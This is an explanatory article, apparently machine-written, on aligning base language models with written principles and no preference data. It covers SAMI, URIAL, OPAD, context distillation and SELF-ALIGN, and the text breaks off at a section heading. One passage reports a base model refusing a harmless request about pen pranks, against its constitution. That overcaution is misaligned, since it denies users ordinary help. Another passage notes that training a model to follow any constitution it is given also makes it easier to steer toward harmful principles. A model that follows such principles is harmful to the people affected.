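# Aligning base language models with stated principles and no preference data

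## Base models, principles and preference data

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers build one by training a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. The base model has learned a lot about the world and about how people write, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Alignment here means the further work of making the model's responses fit what its developers and users want. Post-training means all training after pretraining that shapes the model's behaviour.

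Most alignment relies on preference data, which records which of two or more responses to the same query is better. Collecting this data is slow and expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to do without some or all of it. One way is to write down principles. A principle is a sentence or short passage in ordinary language that states how responses should be, for example "Summaries should be brief and to the point, avoiding unnecessary details." A constitution is a set of principles given to the model together. *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information* (Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues, Stanford University, 2024) introduced SAMI, a method that trains a base model to follow constitutions without any preference data. It builds on the idea that a base model already weakly links descriptions of behavior to matching behavior, and that training can strengthen the link.

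### What a base model does

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given any stretch of text, a base model produces a probability for every possible next token. To generate a response, software picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. If the text is a question, the model continues it with whatever tends to follow such text in documents, which may not be an answer.

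If someone types "How do I get candle wax out of a carpet?" into a base model, the model may continue the text as a forum thread, because that sentence often opens a forum post on the web. It may write more complaints from the same poster, then a second user with the same problem, then a third who recommends a warm iron and brown paper. The answer could be somewhere in the thread, but it could also be missing or wrong, since real threads contain many wrong answers.

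*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on post-training, shows how Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continues an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly names George W. Bush. It then goes on to the governor of Florida, then John McCain, then an executive order on faith-based organisations, then a deadline under a gambling law, and ends with the calendar properties of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, names Bush and gives the dates of his two terms in two sentences, then stops.

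*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes a small Brazilian-Portuguese model whose developers asked it about the football club Flamengo in an unfamiliar chat format. The output ended in an invented fan forum, with visitors' comments and a made-up web address. The model had already been trained on instructions, but without the familiar formatting it returned to something like a base model's behaviour. This suggests that the habit of answering questions can be shallow in a small model.

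A base model can also score text that it did not write, and the methods in this field depend heavily on that. Call the prompt $x$ and the response $y$, with tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given everything before it:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09. Such products shrink very fast. A response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a probability of about $8 \times 10^{-31}$. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

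$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The log-probability of the 100-token response is about −69, which is much easier to handle than the probability itself. Log-probabilities are negative, and values nearer to zero mean more probable text. Each extra token usually lowers the total, so comparing a long response with a short one needs some care.

The prompt can include a constitution. For example, a model can compute the log-probability of the same short summary of a Reddit post after a prompt that asks for brevity and after one that asks for padding, without anyone judging the summary. If the log-probabilities are −40 and −42, the summary is about seven times as likely when the prompt asks for brevity ($e^2 \approx 7.4$).

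### How alignment from rankings works

The established method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three main steps. First, developers fine-tune the base model on demonstrations, which are example responses that someone wrote or selected to show the desired behaviour. This step, called instruction tuning, gets the model to answer questions at all. Next, the tuned model generates pairs of responses to many queries, and people mark which response in each pair they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a query and a response and returns a single number. Training pushes this number higher for the preferred response than for the rejected one. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more probable.

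A penalty keeps the language model close to its original version. The reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the language model can drift away from such responses or produce only a handful of high-scoring ones.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a method that is much simpler than RLHF but still needs ranked pairs of responses. DPO trains the language model directly on these pairs, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, and a pair counts for more when the model's implicit scores put it in the wrong order.

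A good reason to use rankings is that, as Lambert points out, it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But a ranking is only relative, so the preferred response can be mistaken as long as the other one is worse.

Human preference data is expensive. Lambert puts a single human preference in 2026 at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. He describes a contract of roughly $500,000 with a data vendor as small. Such a contract might run for six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a good part of the early batches. Developers also have to pay more than once. Rankings seem to work best when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so rankings collected for an older model may work poorly for a new one.

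A model can do the ranking instead, for less than a cent per comparison. At these rates, 100,000 comparisons cost at least $100,000 from people and under $1,000 from a model, but the model's labels often differ from people's. *RLTHF* (2025), a study of how to combine the two, used OpenAI's GPT-4o for the initial labels. Their accuracy, measured against human preferences, was 74.7% on HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues about helpfulness and harmlessness, and 78.8% on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. Sending 6% to 7% of the comparisons to people raised both figures to about 88% or more. Some of the initial gap must come from inconsistency among the human labellers, whose judgements Lambert describes as noisy but low in bias. Model labels are consistent, but their errors tend to go in the same direction.

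### The link that training is meant to strengthen

SAMI avoids both kinds of ranking because Fränken and colleagues hypothesise that pretraining already gives base models "a weak statistical connection" between principles in natural language and the behaviour that would realise them. For example, a brief summary should have a somewhat higher log-probability when the prompt asks for brevity. The connection need only hold for some queries.

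Such a connection might come from web text, which contains many instructions followed by text that complies with them, such as an assignment followed by the essay, or a request for a summary followed by the summary. A model that didn't use the instruction would predict the rest of the document less accurately.

Fränken and colleagues measured the link before any training by estimating conditional mutual information, which is how much knowing the constitution helps predict the response to a given query. On summaries, with principles written by a small model, the estimate was 0.10 for Mistral 7B and 0.19 for Mixtral 8x7B, both base models. On dialogue, the estimate for Mistral 7B was much higher, at 1.27 for queries that test helpfulness and 1.91 for queries that test harmlessness. "Weak" is therefore a fair description of the link on summaries, but perhaps less fair on dialogue. The estimate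 shows only that responses differ from one constitution to another, which they can do without complying with either.

If the hypothesis is right, SAMI is a case of elicitation, which means it gets a model to show behaviour it already has rather than teaching it something new. Lambert takes a similar view of post-training in general, comparing the base model to the chassis of a racing car, around which a team finds large improvements over a season. But he thinks this view is likely to hold only for light post-training, and not for the long reinforcement learning runs behind frontier models. SAMI's training is very light. Fränken and colleagues accept that the method also needs at least a weak connection to begin with. If a principle described conduct with no trace in the pretraining text, the method would have nothing to amplify.

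### What "without preference data" can mean

"No preference data" can mean several things, some much stricter than others. The least strict is that no person ranked any responses. Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model rank responses using written principles, did not fully meet even this condition in its original form, though it is often treated as the standard example. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), its reward model learned from model-made labels for harmlessness and human-made labels for helpfulness.

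In a stronger sense, "no preference data" means that neither people nor a model rank responses. Several methods meet this standard by using demonstrations instead. In earlier work reviewed by Fränken and colleagues, Sun and colleagues aligned a base model with about 300 lines of human annotation, and Zhou and colleagues did so with 1,000 example responses. Lin and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and put principles and a few sample answers in the prompt. A method that uses neither rankings nor demonstrations needs another source of training signal.

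The most demanding claim is that the process uses no instruction-tuned model at any stage, whether to write principles, filter responses or judge results. Instruction-tuned models are trained on demonstrations, and often on rankings too, so using one lets that data influence the process indirectly.

SAMI trains its model without human rankings, model-made rankings or demonstrations. Fränken and colleagues take their queries from HH-RLHF and TL;DR, two datasets with preference labels, but discard the labels. The prompt used to generate responses from the base model includes a sample layout, with bracketed placeholders instead of an actual example.

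SAMI does not meet the most demanding condition. An instruction-tuned model writes its principles, either Claude Opus, a strong model from Anthropic, or the much weaker Mistral 7B Instruct. The wording of those principles enters the training and brings with it whatever the writer's own post-training taught it about being helpful or harmless. GPT-4 judges which responses fit the constitution better, but its verdicts are never used in training, so they affect only how far to trust the results.

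People also intervened in two small ways. Fränken and colleagues shortened the dialogue principles by hand because Claude Opus had written them too long. They also removed generated dialogue responses that began with "I'm sorry", so that the model would not overfit to evasive replies. That filter reflects a judgement that some responses are worse than others, but they applied it as a blanket rule rather than pair by pair, so it does not turn SAMI into a preference method. Still, it makes their claim that SAMI works without "human oversight" a little too strong.

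### Knowing a principle, following it, and acting on it unprompted

A model can stand in three different relations to a principle, and evidence for one of them is easily taken as evidence for another.

A model recognizes what a principle requires if it can distinguish responses that fit the principle from responses that do not. If the principle is to be concise, one could test this by showing the model two responses and asking which is more concise, or by comparing log-probabilities as above. A model follows a principle when told to if its own responses fit when the principle is in the prompt. It acts on the principle without being told if its responses fit when the prompt contains only the query.

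Knowledge does not guarantee either kind of behavior. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should be aware of it but should not assert it in half of its answers on the subject. Likewise, a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes so that it can correct them, but should not make them. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting human text, including its errors, so a base model may well repeat errors that it has the knowledge to avoid.

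A base model can also fail to follow a principle that is in its prompt. One constitution in the SAMI experiments requires the model to respond to improper requests with detailed alternatives. With this constitution in its prompt, Mistral 7B responded to a query about pranks with a pen by apologising and refusing to discuss them. The refusal was cautious, but it did not follow the constitution. After SAMI training, the model declined to suggest illegal or unethical pranks and then listed harmless ones, such as hiding a message in origami.

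The model trained by Fränken and colleagues began its reasons with the words "As per the constitution". When asked for an actor's email address, it replied that giving out personal information was outside "the scope of my constitution". These references would be odd to a user who has never seen a constitution, and they suggest that the model was relying on the text in its prompt. Fränken and colleagues also placed the constitution before the query when they tested the model on dialogue and summaries. Their win rates therefore measure how well the model follows a constitution it is given, and leave open whether training also improves its behavior when the constitution is absent.

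RLHF and DPO normally aim to shape how a model behaves when it is given no principles. The ranked responses answer ordinary queries, and training shifts the model's behaviour on such queries generally. A model trained to follow whatever principles it receives is easier to steer, towards harmful behaviour as well as good. SAMI's training set includes constitutions with instructions to disregard ethics, because the method needs opposing principles to contrast, and Fränken and colleagues acknowledge that their approach could help to produce models that follow harmful principles. How well a model follows a constitution is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave without one.

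## Putting principles in the prompt, and training the effect into the weights

The simplest way to use the link between principles and behaviour is to put the principles at the top of the prompt and let the base model continue the text. The weights stay the same, so the result shows how well the model can already follow principles. But the principles take up space in every prompt, and the model often follows them only partly. Some methods strengthen the principles' effect during generation. Others train the model to respond without the principles in its prompt as it would with them.

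### URIAL's fixed prompt

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced URIAL, which puts the same 671 words before every query. The first line describes what follows as a list of conversations between a human and an AI assistant. A short preamble then states principles that Lin and colleagues adapted from the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before a conversation) of Llama 2 Chat, Meta's tuned model. Under these principles, the assistant should give helpful, honest, well-structured and detailed answers in an engaging tone. It must not produce fake, harmful or illegal content, even where such content might help, and it may decline controversial topics.

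Three example queries with answers follow. In the first, the user asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money, and the answer is a sympathetic refusal that suggests talking to someone or reporting the theft. In the other two, the user asks how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and what the common types of renewable energy are. Both of those answers greet the user and then give a numbered list. Lin and colleagues wrote the answers in this style because their comparison of base and tuned models suggested that tuning mostly changes style.

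The test of URIAL used 1,000 queries from existing datasets. GPT-4 scored the responses to 800 ordinary queries for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, on a scale of 1 to 5. ChatGPT scored the responses to the other 200 queries, which were malicious, for safety. People who compared pairs of responses agreed with the models' judgements 87.8% of the time. The average scores were as follows.

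| Base model | Plain question-and-answer template | URIAL | Developer's tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

Ordinary examples, without the preamble or the restyled answers, raised Llama 2 7B's score only to 3.18. Retrieving the most similar examples for each query from a pool of 800,000 raised it to 3.72, still well below the score with URIAL's fixed prompt.

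Lin and colleagues conclude that when the base model is strong, tuning may matter less than people had believed. Their own test scores support this, but the test may be too easy to separate good models. GPT-4 scored 4.80, 0.06 above Llama 2 70B with URIAL, even though they found that open models, including those with URIAL, were still weak at coding and mathematics.

### How far prompting falls short of fine-tuning

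URIAL did less well on a harder test. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) ran it on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores out of 10. Only 8% of the queries in Lin and colleagues' original tests came from MT-Bench. For all nine base models, the developer's tuned version had a higher average score than URIAL. URIAL scored higher on the first turn for only two models, Llama 2 70B and the first version of Mistral 7B, both of which Lin and colleagues had used in their tests.

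The gap was wider for some stronger models. Llama 2 70B averaged 7.11 with URIAL and 7.20 after tuning, but Llama 3 70B averaged 6.40 with URIAL and 8.74 after tuning. The base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 with URIAL, and the tuned version from March 2023 scored 8.99. This counts against the idea that a better base model needs less tuning, but the developers' tuning may also have improved between generations, and the comparison cannot separate the two changes.

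Much of the gap comes from the second turn, where the base GPT-4's score fell to 5.04 from 7.96 on the first. URIAL's examples each contain a single query and answer, so the prompt never shows a follow-up. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, the second-turn score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, still below the tuned version's 7.73.

Adding random examples from a high-quality instruction dataset improved first-turn scores only up to around 30 examples. Searching for the best examples to add worked better. Adding one example found this way raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.61, and adding three raised it to 7.81, still below the tuned model's 8.27.

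Zhao and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning on equal amounts of data. On the first turn, the two performed almost identically for Mistral 7B with up to 50 examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed at least 2,000 to match the best prompt. On the second turn, fine-tuning did clearly better, even though both methods used single-turn examples. Fine-tuning seems to carry over better to situations the examples do not cover.

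### How much the principles contribute

URIAL combines principles with examples, so its overall scores do not show how much each contributes. Zhao and colleagues tested their effects separately on version 0.2 of Mistral 7B. They tried every subset of the three examples, including none, with and without the preamble. The preamble made no clear difference on either turn. More examples raised the first-turn score and lowered the second-turn score.

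They then tested the examples' questions and answers separately. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.25 on the first turn with no examples. Three questions without answers lowered this to 4.48, while three answers without questions raised it to 6.83, close to the 6.95 it scored with complete examples. Pairing the questions with answers from unrelated categories lowered the score to 3.73. The model seems to learn from the prompt mainly what a good answer looks like.

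Some of URIAL's performance does not come from the prompt. Lin and colleagues always chose the most probable next token and penalized repetition. With the same settings and no examples, Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on the first turn, compared with 7.00 with URIAL.

The principles may still have an effect. MT-Bench tests the quality of answers to ordinary requests, while much of URIAL's preamble is about avoiding harm, and Zhao and colleagues did not test safety. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that the preamble may matter for safety. When they kept the preamble but only one example, about renewable energy, Llama 2 70B scored 4.88 for safety, compared with 1.50 with the plain template. That prompt does not demonstrate a refusal, and its instructions about harm are all in the preamble. The example may also have helped, because a model imitating a courteous assistant is perhaps more likely to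 refuse a malicious request. Lin and colleagues do not report a run with the example and no preamble, which would settle the question.

The smaller Llama 2 7B needed more examples. With the usual three, it scored 4.29 for safety, and adding five more, including one about safety, raised this to 4.97.

### Amplifying a principle during decoding

Putting a principle in the prompt usually changes the model's next-token probabilities, even when the model follows the principle only in part. Some methods of decoding (choosing tokens from these probabilities) measure this change and enlarge it. At each step, the model computes the probabilities twice, once with the principle in the prompt and once without.

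Call the query $x$, the principle $c$ and a candidate for the next token $y_t$. Both computations also include the response so far, which the formulas below leave out. The simplest method adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the difference:

$$p(y_t) = \pi(y_t \mid x, c) + \alpha\,[\pi(y_t \mid x, c) - \pi(y_t \mid x)]$$

This can produce negative values. If the principle lowers a token's probability from 0.10 to 0.02, then $\alpha = 1$ gives −0.06. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On-the-fly Preference Alignment via Principle-Guided Decoding*, propose a method called OPAD that uses the ratio of the two probabilities instead:

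$$p(y_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(y_t \mid x, c)\left(\frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, c)}{\pi(y_t \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Here $Z$ rescales the results to add up to 1, and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger amplification. The published formula also includes the ratio for the previous token. That token is already fixed, so its ratio is the same for every candidate and cancels in the rescaling.

Suppose the principle is that summaries should be brief, and a summary so far reads "The poster moved out". For simplicity, assume there are only three possible next tokens.

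| Next token | Without principle | With principle | OPAD, β = 2 | OPAD, β = 1 | OPAD, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| full stop | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| "and" | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| "because" | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

With $\beta = 1$, the full stop gets $0.40 \times (0.40/0.20) = 0.80$ before rescaling, "and" gets about 0.34, and "because" gets about 0.11. Dividing each by their total, 1.25, gives the probabilities in the table. With the principle in the prompt but no amplification, "and" is still the most probable token, so software that always picks the top token would continue the sentence, whereas with OPAD it would end the sentence.

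Zhu and colleagues mainly tested OPAD on Vicuna 7B and Mistral 7B Instruct, which they call base models although both have been instruction-tuned. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's responses under OPAD with the same model's responses when the principle was simply included in the prompt. For Mistral, OPAD won 38.8% of comparisons on summaries and lost 31.0%. On dialogue it won 38.3% and lost 22.3%. The rest were ties, so the improvement on these general tasks is modest.

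OPAD helped more when the principle assigned the model a role, such as that of an experienced researcher. On these queries, with Llama 3 70B as the judge, OPAD won 56.0% of comparisons and lost 7.5% for Vicuna 7B. For Vicuna 33B, it won 39.5% and lost 12.5%, since the larger model already follows such instructions fairly well. For Pythia 2.8B, the smallest model in this comparison, it won 30.3% and lost 22.8%. Zhu and colleagues think that small models often lack the knowledge or ability to respond well.

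OPAD roughly doubles the time needed to generate each token, from about 0.037 to 0.073 seconds for Vicuna 7B. Too much amplification also makes its responses worse. On the role-based queries, OPAD won 55.5% of comparisons and lost 7.3% with $\beta = 2$, but won 39.0% and lost 48.8% with $\beta = 0.5$, where the amplification is stronger. The method enlarges every change the principle makes to the probabilities, including unwanted ones, and Zhu and colleagues warn that it can make responses rigid or formulaic.

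Preference data can still give better results. Zhu and colleagues also generated 16 responses and kept the one scored highest by a reward model trained on human rankings. On dialogue with Vicuna 7B, this method beat OPAD in 36.3% of comparisons and lost in 25.3%.

### Context distillation

Training can make the effect of a prompt permanent. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) introduced context distillation, which trains a model to make the same predictions without a prompt as it made with the prompt. The paper's prompt was 4,600 words long and consisted of fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. It contained no written principles, but the method works with any text, including a constitution.

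It might seem simpler to fine-tune the model on the prompt itself, but this teaches something different. If a prompt lists the numbers from 1 to 63, a model will predict 64 next. A model fine-tuned on that list learns to count, but it does not expect a new text to begin with 64. Askell and colleagues wanted the model to behave as if it had just read the prompt, so they trained it to match the prompted model's predictions on other text. The quantity that training reduces is

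$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

where $C$ is the prompt, $X$ is the other text, $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the model in training. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero only when they are identical. In the brevity example, the divergence between the probabilities with and without the principle is

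$$0.40\ln\frac{0.40}{0.20} + 0.45\ln\frac{0.45}{0.60} + 0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.20} \approx 0.10$$

Training would lower this by moving the unprompted probabilities towards 0.40, 0.45 and 0.15.

Askell and colleagues put their prompt before samples of text and ran a 52-billion-parameter model on them. Half came from ordinary pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. At each position they stored the probabilities of the 50 most likely next tokens and grouped the rest together. They then fine-tuned models of several sizes to match these probabilities without the prompt.

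Distillation reduced toxic language about as much as the prompt did. Contractors who talked to both versions preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues treat as weak evidence that distillation loses some of the prompt's effect.

The prompt also improved the models' scores on about 50 comparisons testing harmlessness, although none of its conversations showed the assistant resisting a harmful request. Examples can therefore affect behaviour they do not demonstrate, which is another reason not to attribute URIAL's safety scores entirely to its preamble.

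### Dromedary and SELF-ALIGN

*Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar idea to written principles. Its four-stage method, SELF-ALIGN, turned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, into an assistant called Dromedary.

The first stage produces queries. Sun and colleagues started with 175 existing handwritten instructions and had the base model generate more like them. They also listed 20 types of difficult question, such as those needing legal expertise or knowledge of future events, and had the model invent topics and questions for each. The two steps produced about 367,000 queries.

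In the second stage, the base model answers the queries with sixteen principles and five examples in its prompt. Under one principle, the assistant "should actively discourage users from engaging in illegal, immoral, or harmful topics". Others cover candour, outdated knowledge, step-by-step reasoning and creativity. Each example includes a passage of "internal thoughts" before the answer, identifying the relevant principles. For a question about who is president in 2025, this passage includes the model's 2021 knowledge cutoff and the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge. After removing low-quality responses, Sun and colleagues had about 259,000 query-response pairs.

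The third stage, called principle engraving, fine-tunes the original base model on these pairs. The training data leaves out the principles, examples and internal thoughts, so the model learns to answer queries directly. It also no longer needs a prompt of about 1,800 tokens.

The resulting model tended to give answers that were too brief, and it sometimes recited Wikipedia passages without answering the question. In the fourth stage, Sun and colleagues prompted it to give fuller answers, then trained the base model on about 359,000 of them with that prompt removed.

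The whole process used fewer than 300 lines of human annotation, consisting of 195 seed prompts, sixteen principles and five examples. This count excludes 910 stock query-response pairs, adapted from the Vicuna project, that help the model identify itself correctly. Even so, SELF-ALIGN is stricter than SAMI in one respect, because it did not need an instruction-tuned model for its principles or responses. People wrote the principles, and the base model generated the responses.

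Most of the measured improvement was in harmlessness. On a test in which a model chooses the better of two answers, LLaMA 65B scored 0.77 overall and the model from the third stage scored 0.85. The harmlessness score rose from 0.71 to 0.91, but helpfulness rose only from 0.83 to 0.86 and honesty from 0.72 to 0.74. The fourth stage lowered the overall score to 0.83.

On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the share of truthful answers rose from 0.57 to 0.74 after the third stage. The share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose only from 0.53 to 0.57, so most of the extra truthful answers were uninformative. The final model scored 0.72 for truthful answers and 0.61 for answers that were both truthful and informative.

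Sun and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to compare responses to general questions, this time with two example conversations in Dromedary's prompt. Dromedary did better than Alpaca and Text-Davinci-003 but worse than ChatGPT and Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations. These models are all old now, but Dromedary still shows that a base model could generate most of its own training data from a few principles and examples. Sun and colleagues did not test the effect of removing individual principles.

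### Distillation on the model's own responses

For distillation, Askell and colleagues used existing documents, and Sun and colleagues used responses from a prompted model. In use, however, a model has to continue text it has written itself, including any mistakes. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the student write responses without the prompt. The student then learns to match the next-token probabilities of a teacher that has the prompt.

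Ye and colleagues also reverse the order of the two models in the divergence. Askell and colleagues' version mainly penalises the student for giving low probability to tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability, while the reverse version mainly penalises it for giving high probability to tokens the teacher rates as unlikely. In tests on mathematics, text-based games and specialised tasks, Ye and colleagues report higher accuracy than with other methods and less damage to the model's other abilities. They also use the method to train the effect of an optimised system prompt into a model, but their tests measure task performance more than values.

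*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) uses this kind of training with constitutions. The teacher and student share one set of weights, but the student also has an adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights that is switched off when the model acts as teacher. The teacher's system prompt contains a constitution of numbered character traits and an instruction not to disclose them. The student trains without a system prompt, so it has to learn to show the traits unprompted. Training starts from a released chat model, though, so the teacher's ability to follow a constitution may owe a lot to earlier post-training.

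### The limit set by the prompted model

All of these methods depend on how well a model follows principles in its prompt. If context distillation works perfectly, the student behaves exactly like the prompted teacher and ignores any principle the teacher ignores. For example, distilling Mistral 7B's refusal to discuss pranks would only teach the model to refuse even without a constitution in its prompt. A larger teacher can help a small student, but the larger model's behavior then limits the student.

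Amplification can shift a model's behaviour further than prompting does, but only in the direction the principle already shifts it. If a principle leaves the probabilities unchanged, every ratio in OPAD's formula is 1, and changing $\beta$ has no effect. Zhu and colleagues accept that a model lacking the knowledge to respond properly needs training instead.

Sun and colleagues report a partial exception. The base model did better on alignment benchmarks after principle engraving than it had with the principles and examples in its prompt. They suggest that training directly on good responses helps the model generalise. Their filtering may also have helped, since the student learned from the better part of the prompted model's output. But filtering can't help with a principle that the prompted model never follows, because there would be no good responses to keep.

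## The mutual-information objective

SAMI estimates how strongly a model's responses depend on the constitution in the prompt, measured as conditional mutual information, and adjusts the weights to try to increase this dependence. Context distillation, by contrast, trains a model to copy its own prompted behaviour.

### What conditional mutual information measures

SAMI involves three random variables. The query $X$ is sampled uniformly from a dataset. The constitution $C$ combines several statements, each chosen at random from a principle and its antithesis, which states the opposite. The response $Y$ is what the model writes when prompted with both the query and the constitution.

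Write $\pi(y \mid x, c)$ for the probability that the model gives response $y$ to query $x$ under constitution $c$. For a single query, the mutual information between responses and constitutions is

$$I(Y;C \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x, c)}{p(y \mid x)}\right], \qquad p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c)\,\pi(y \mid x, c)$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over randomly chosen constitutions and the model's responses under them. The denominator $p(y \mid x)$, called the marginal probability, is the probability of the response given the query when the constitution is unknown. Averaging the result over all queries gives $I(Y;C \mid X)$.

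Suppose the model can write only two summaries of a post, a short one and a long one, and there are two equally likely constitutions. One asks for brevity and the other for padding. If the model writes the short summary 60% of the time under the first and 40% of the time under the second, it writes it half the time overall. The mutual information is then

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4 \ln\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.02$$

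Mutual information is measured here in nats because the logarithms are natural. It is zero if the model ignores the constitution. It rises to 0.37 with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ with 100% and 0%, because the summary then leaves no doubt about which constitution was in the prompt.

Fixing the query matters because a pie recipe and a reply about picking locks differ mainly in ways that come from their queries and have nothing to do with principles.

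Mutual information is also symmetric, meaning that a constitution carries as much information about the response as the response does about the constitution. SAMI's objective has two halves, one for each direction.

### Why SAMI needs an estimate

The calculation above lists every possible response, which is infeasible for real text because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{45}$ different ten-token responses. Instead, we can sample some responses from the model and average over those.

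The marginal probability requires scoring each response under every possible constitution. On dialogue, SAMI has only four constitutions, so this would be practical. In a later experiment, Fränken and colleagues trained on fifteen summarization principles, two at a time, each in its original or opposite form. That allows 420 constitutions, and scoring every response under all of them would be slow. SAMI uses a small sample of constitutions instead.

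### The InfoNCE bound

For one query, SAMI takes $K$ constitutions, $c_1$ to $c_K$, and has the model write one response under each, $y_1$ to $y_K$. It then computes the probability of every response under every constitution. The first equation in the paper turns these numbers into a lower bound:

$$I(Y;C \mid x) \geq \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log \frac{\pi(y_j \mid x, c_j)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi(y_j \mid x, c_k)}\right]$$

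The numerator is the probability of a response under the constitution that produced it. The denominator is the average probability of the same response under all $K$ constitutions, which stands in for the marginal. Fränken and colleagues call this the contrast over constitutions. (They use $C$ for the number of constitutions as well as for the random variable.)

The bound belongs to the InfoNCE family, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018 for learning representations of data. Their derivation relied on an approximation, but *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) showed that the bound holds without it.

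In SAMI's case there is a short way to see why. Call the average over the sampled constitutions $\bar\pi(y \mid x)$. Subtracting the bound from the true mutual information leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\bar\pi(Y \mid x)\,\|\,p(Y \mid x)\big)\right]$$

This gap is again a Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the average over the sample and the average over all constitutions. It is never negative, so the bound never exceeds the true value. It is zero when the sample contains every constitution once and all are equally likely. With all four dialogue constitutions in the sum, the contrast over constitutions would therefore give the exact mutual information, apart from the error from using a limited number of responses. Training uses two constitutions per query, so the bound is usually below the true value.

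Most uses of InfoNCE require a critic, an extra network trained to score how well two things match. Poole and colleagues show that the best critic is the log-probability of one thing given the other. A language model can compute this log-probability for any response it can write, so SAMI doesn't need to train a critic.

### Guessing the constitution from the response

Bayes' rule gives the bound a simpler meaning. Imagine someone who sees the query, the response and a list of the $K$ constitutions, and has to say which one was in the prompt. If all $K$ were equally likely beforehand, the probability this person should give to constitution $j$ is

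$$p(c_j \mid x, y) = \frac{\pi(y \mid x, c_j)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi(y \mid x, c_k)}$$

The fraction inside the bound is this probability multiplied by $K$. Each term of the contrast over constitutions is therefore

$$\log K + \log p(c_j \mid x, y_j)$$

A random guess between two constitutions is right with probability one half, so the two logarithms cancel and the term is zero. If the response makes the correct constitution certain, the second logarithm is zero and the term equals $\log K$. No term can be larger, so the bound can't exceed 0.693 nats for two constitutions or 1.386 for four.

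In the example below, constitution $c_1$ calls for brevity and $c_2$ calls for padding. The model wrote $y_1$, a 40-token summary, under $c_1$ and $y_2$, a 54-token summary, under $c_2$. The table gives the log-probability of each summary under each constitution.

| | $y_1$ (written under $c_1$) | $y_2$ (written under $c_2$) |
|---|---|---|
| $c_1$, brevity | −40 | −55 |
| $c_2$, padding | −42 | −54 |

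The contrast over constitutions compares the numbers within each column. In the first column, the summary is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times as likely under $c_1$ as under $c_2$, so the probability of guessing $c_1$ is $7.4/8.4 \approx 0.88$. The loss is the negative logarithm of this probability, 0.127. In the second column, the gap is one nat, so the probability of guessing $c_2$ is 0.73 and the loss is 0.313. The average loss is 0.220, and subtracting it from $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ gives an estimate of 0.47 nats.

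The response $y_2$ is far less likely than $y_1$ overall, but this makes no difference here. Both sides of the comparison involve the same response, so adding the same amount to both numbers in a column changes nothing.

### A response can reveal its constitution without being good

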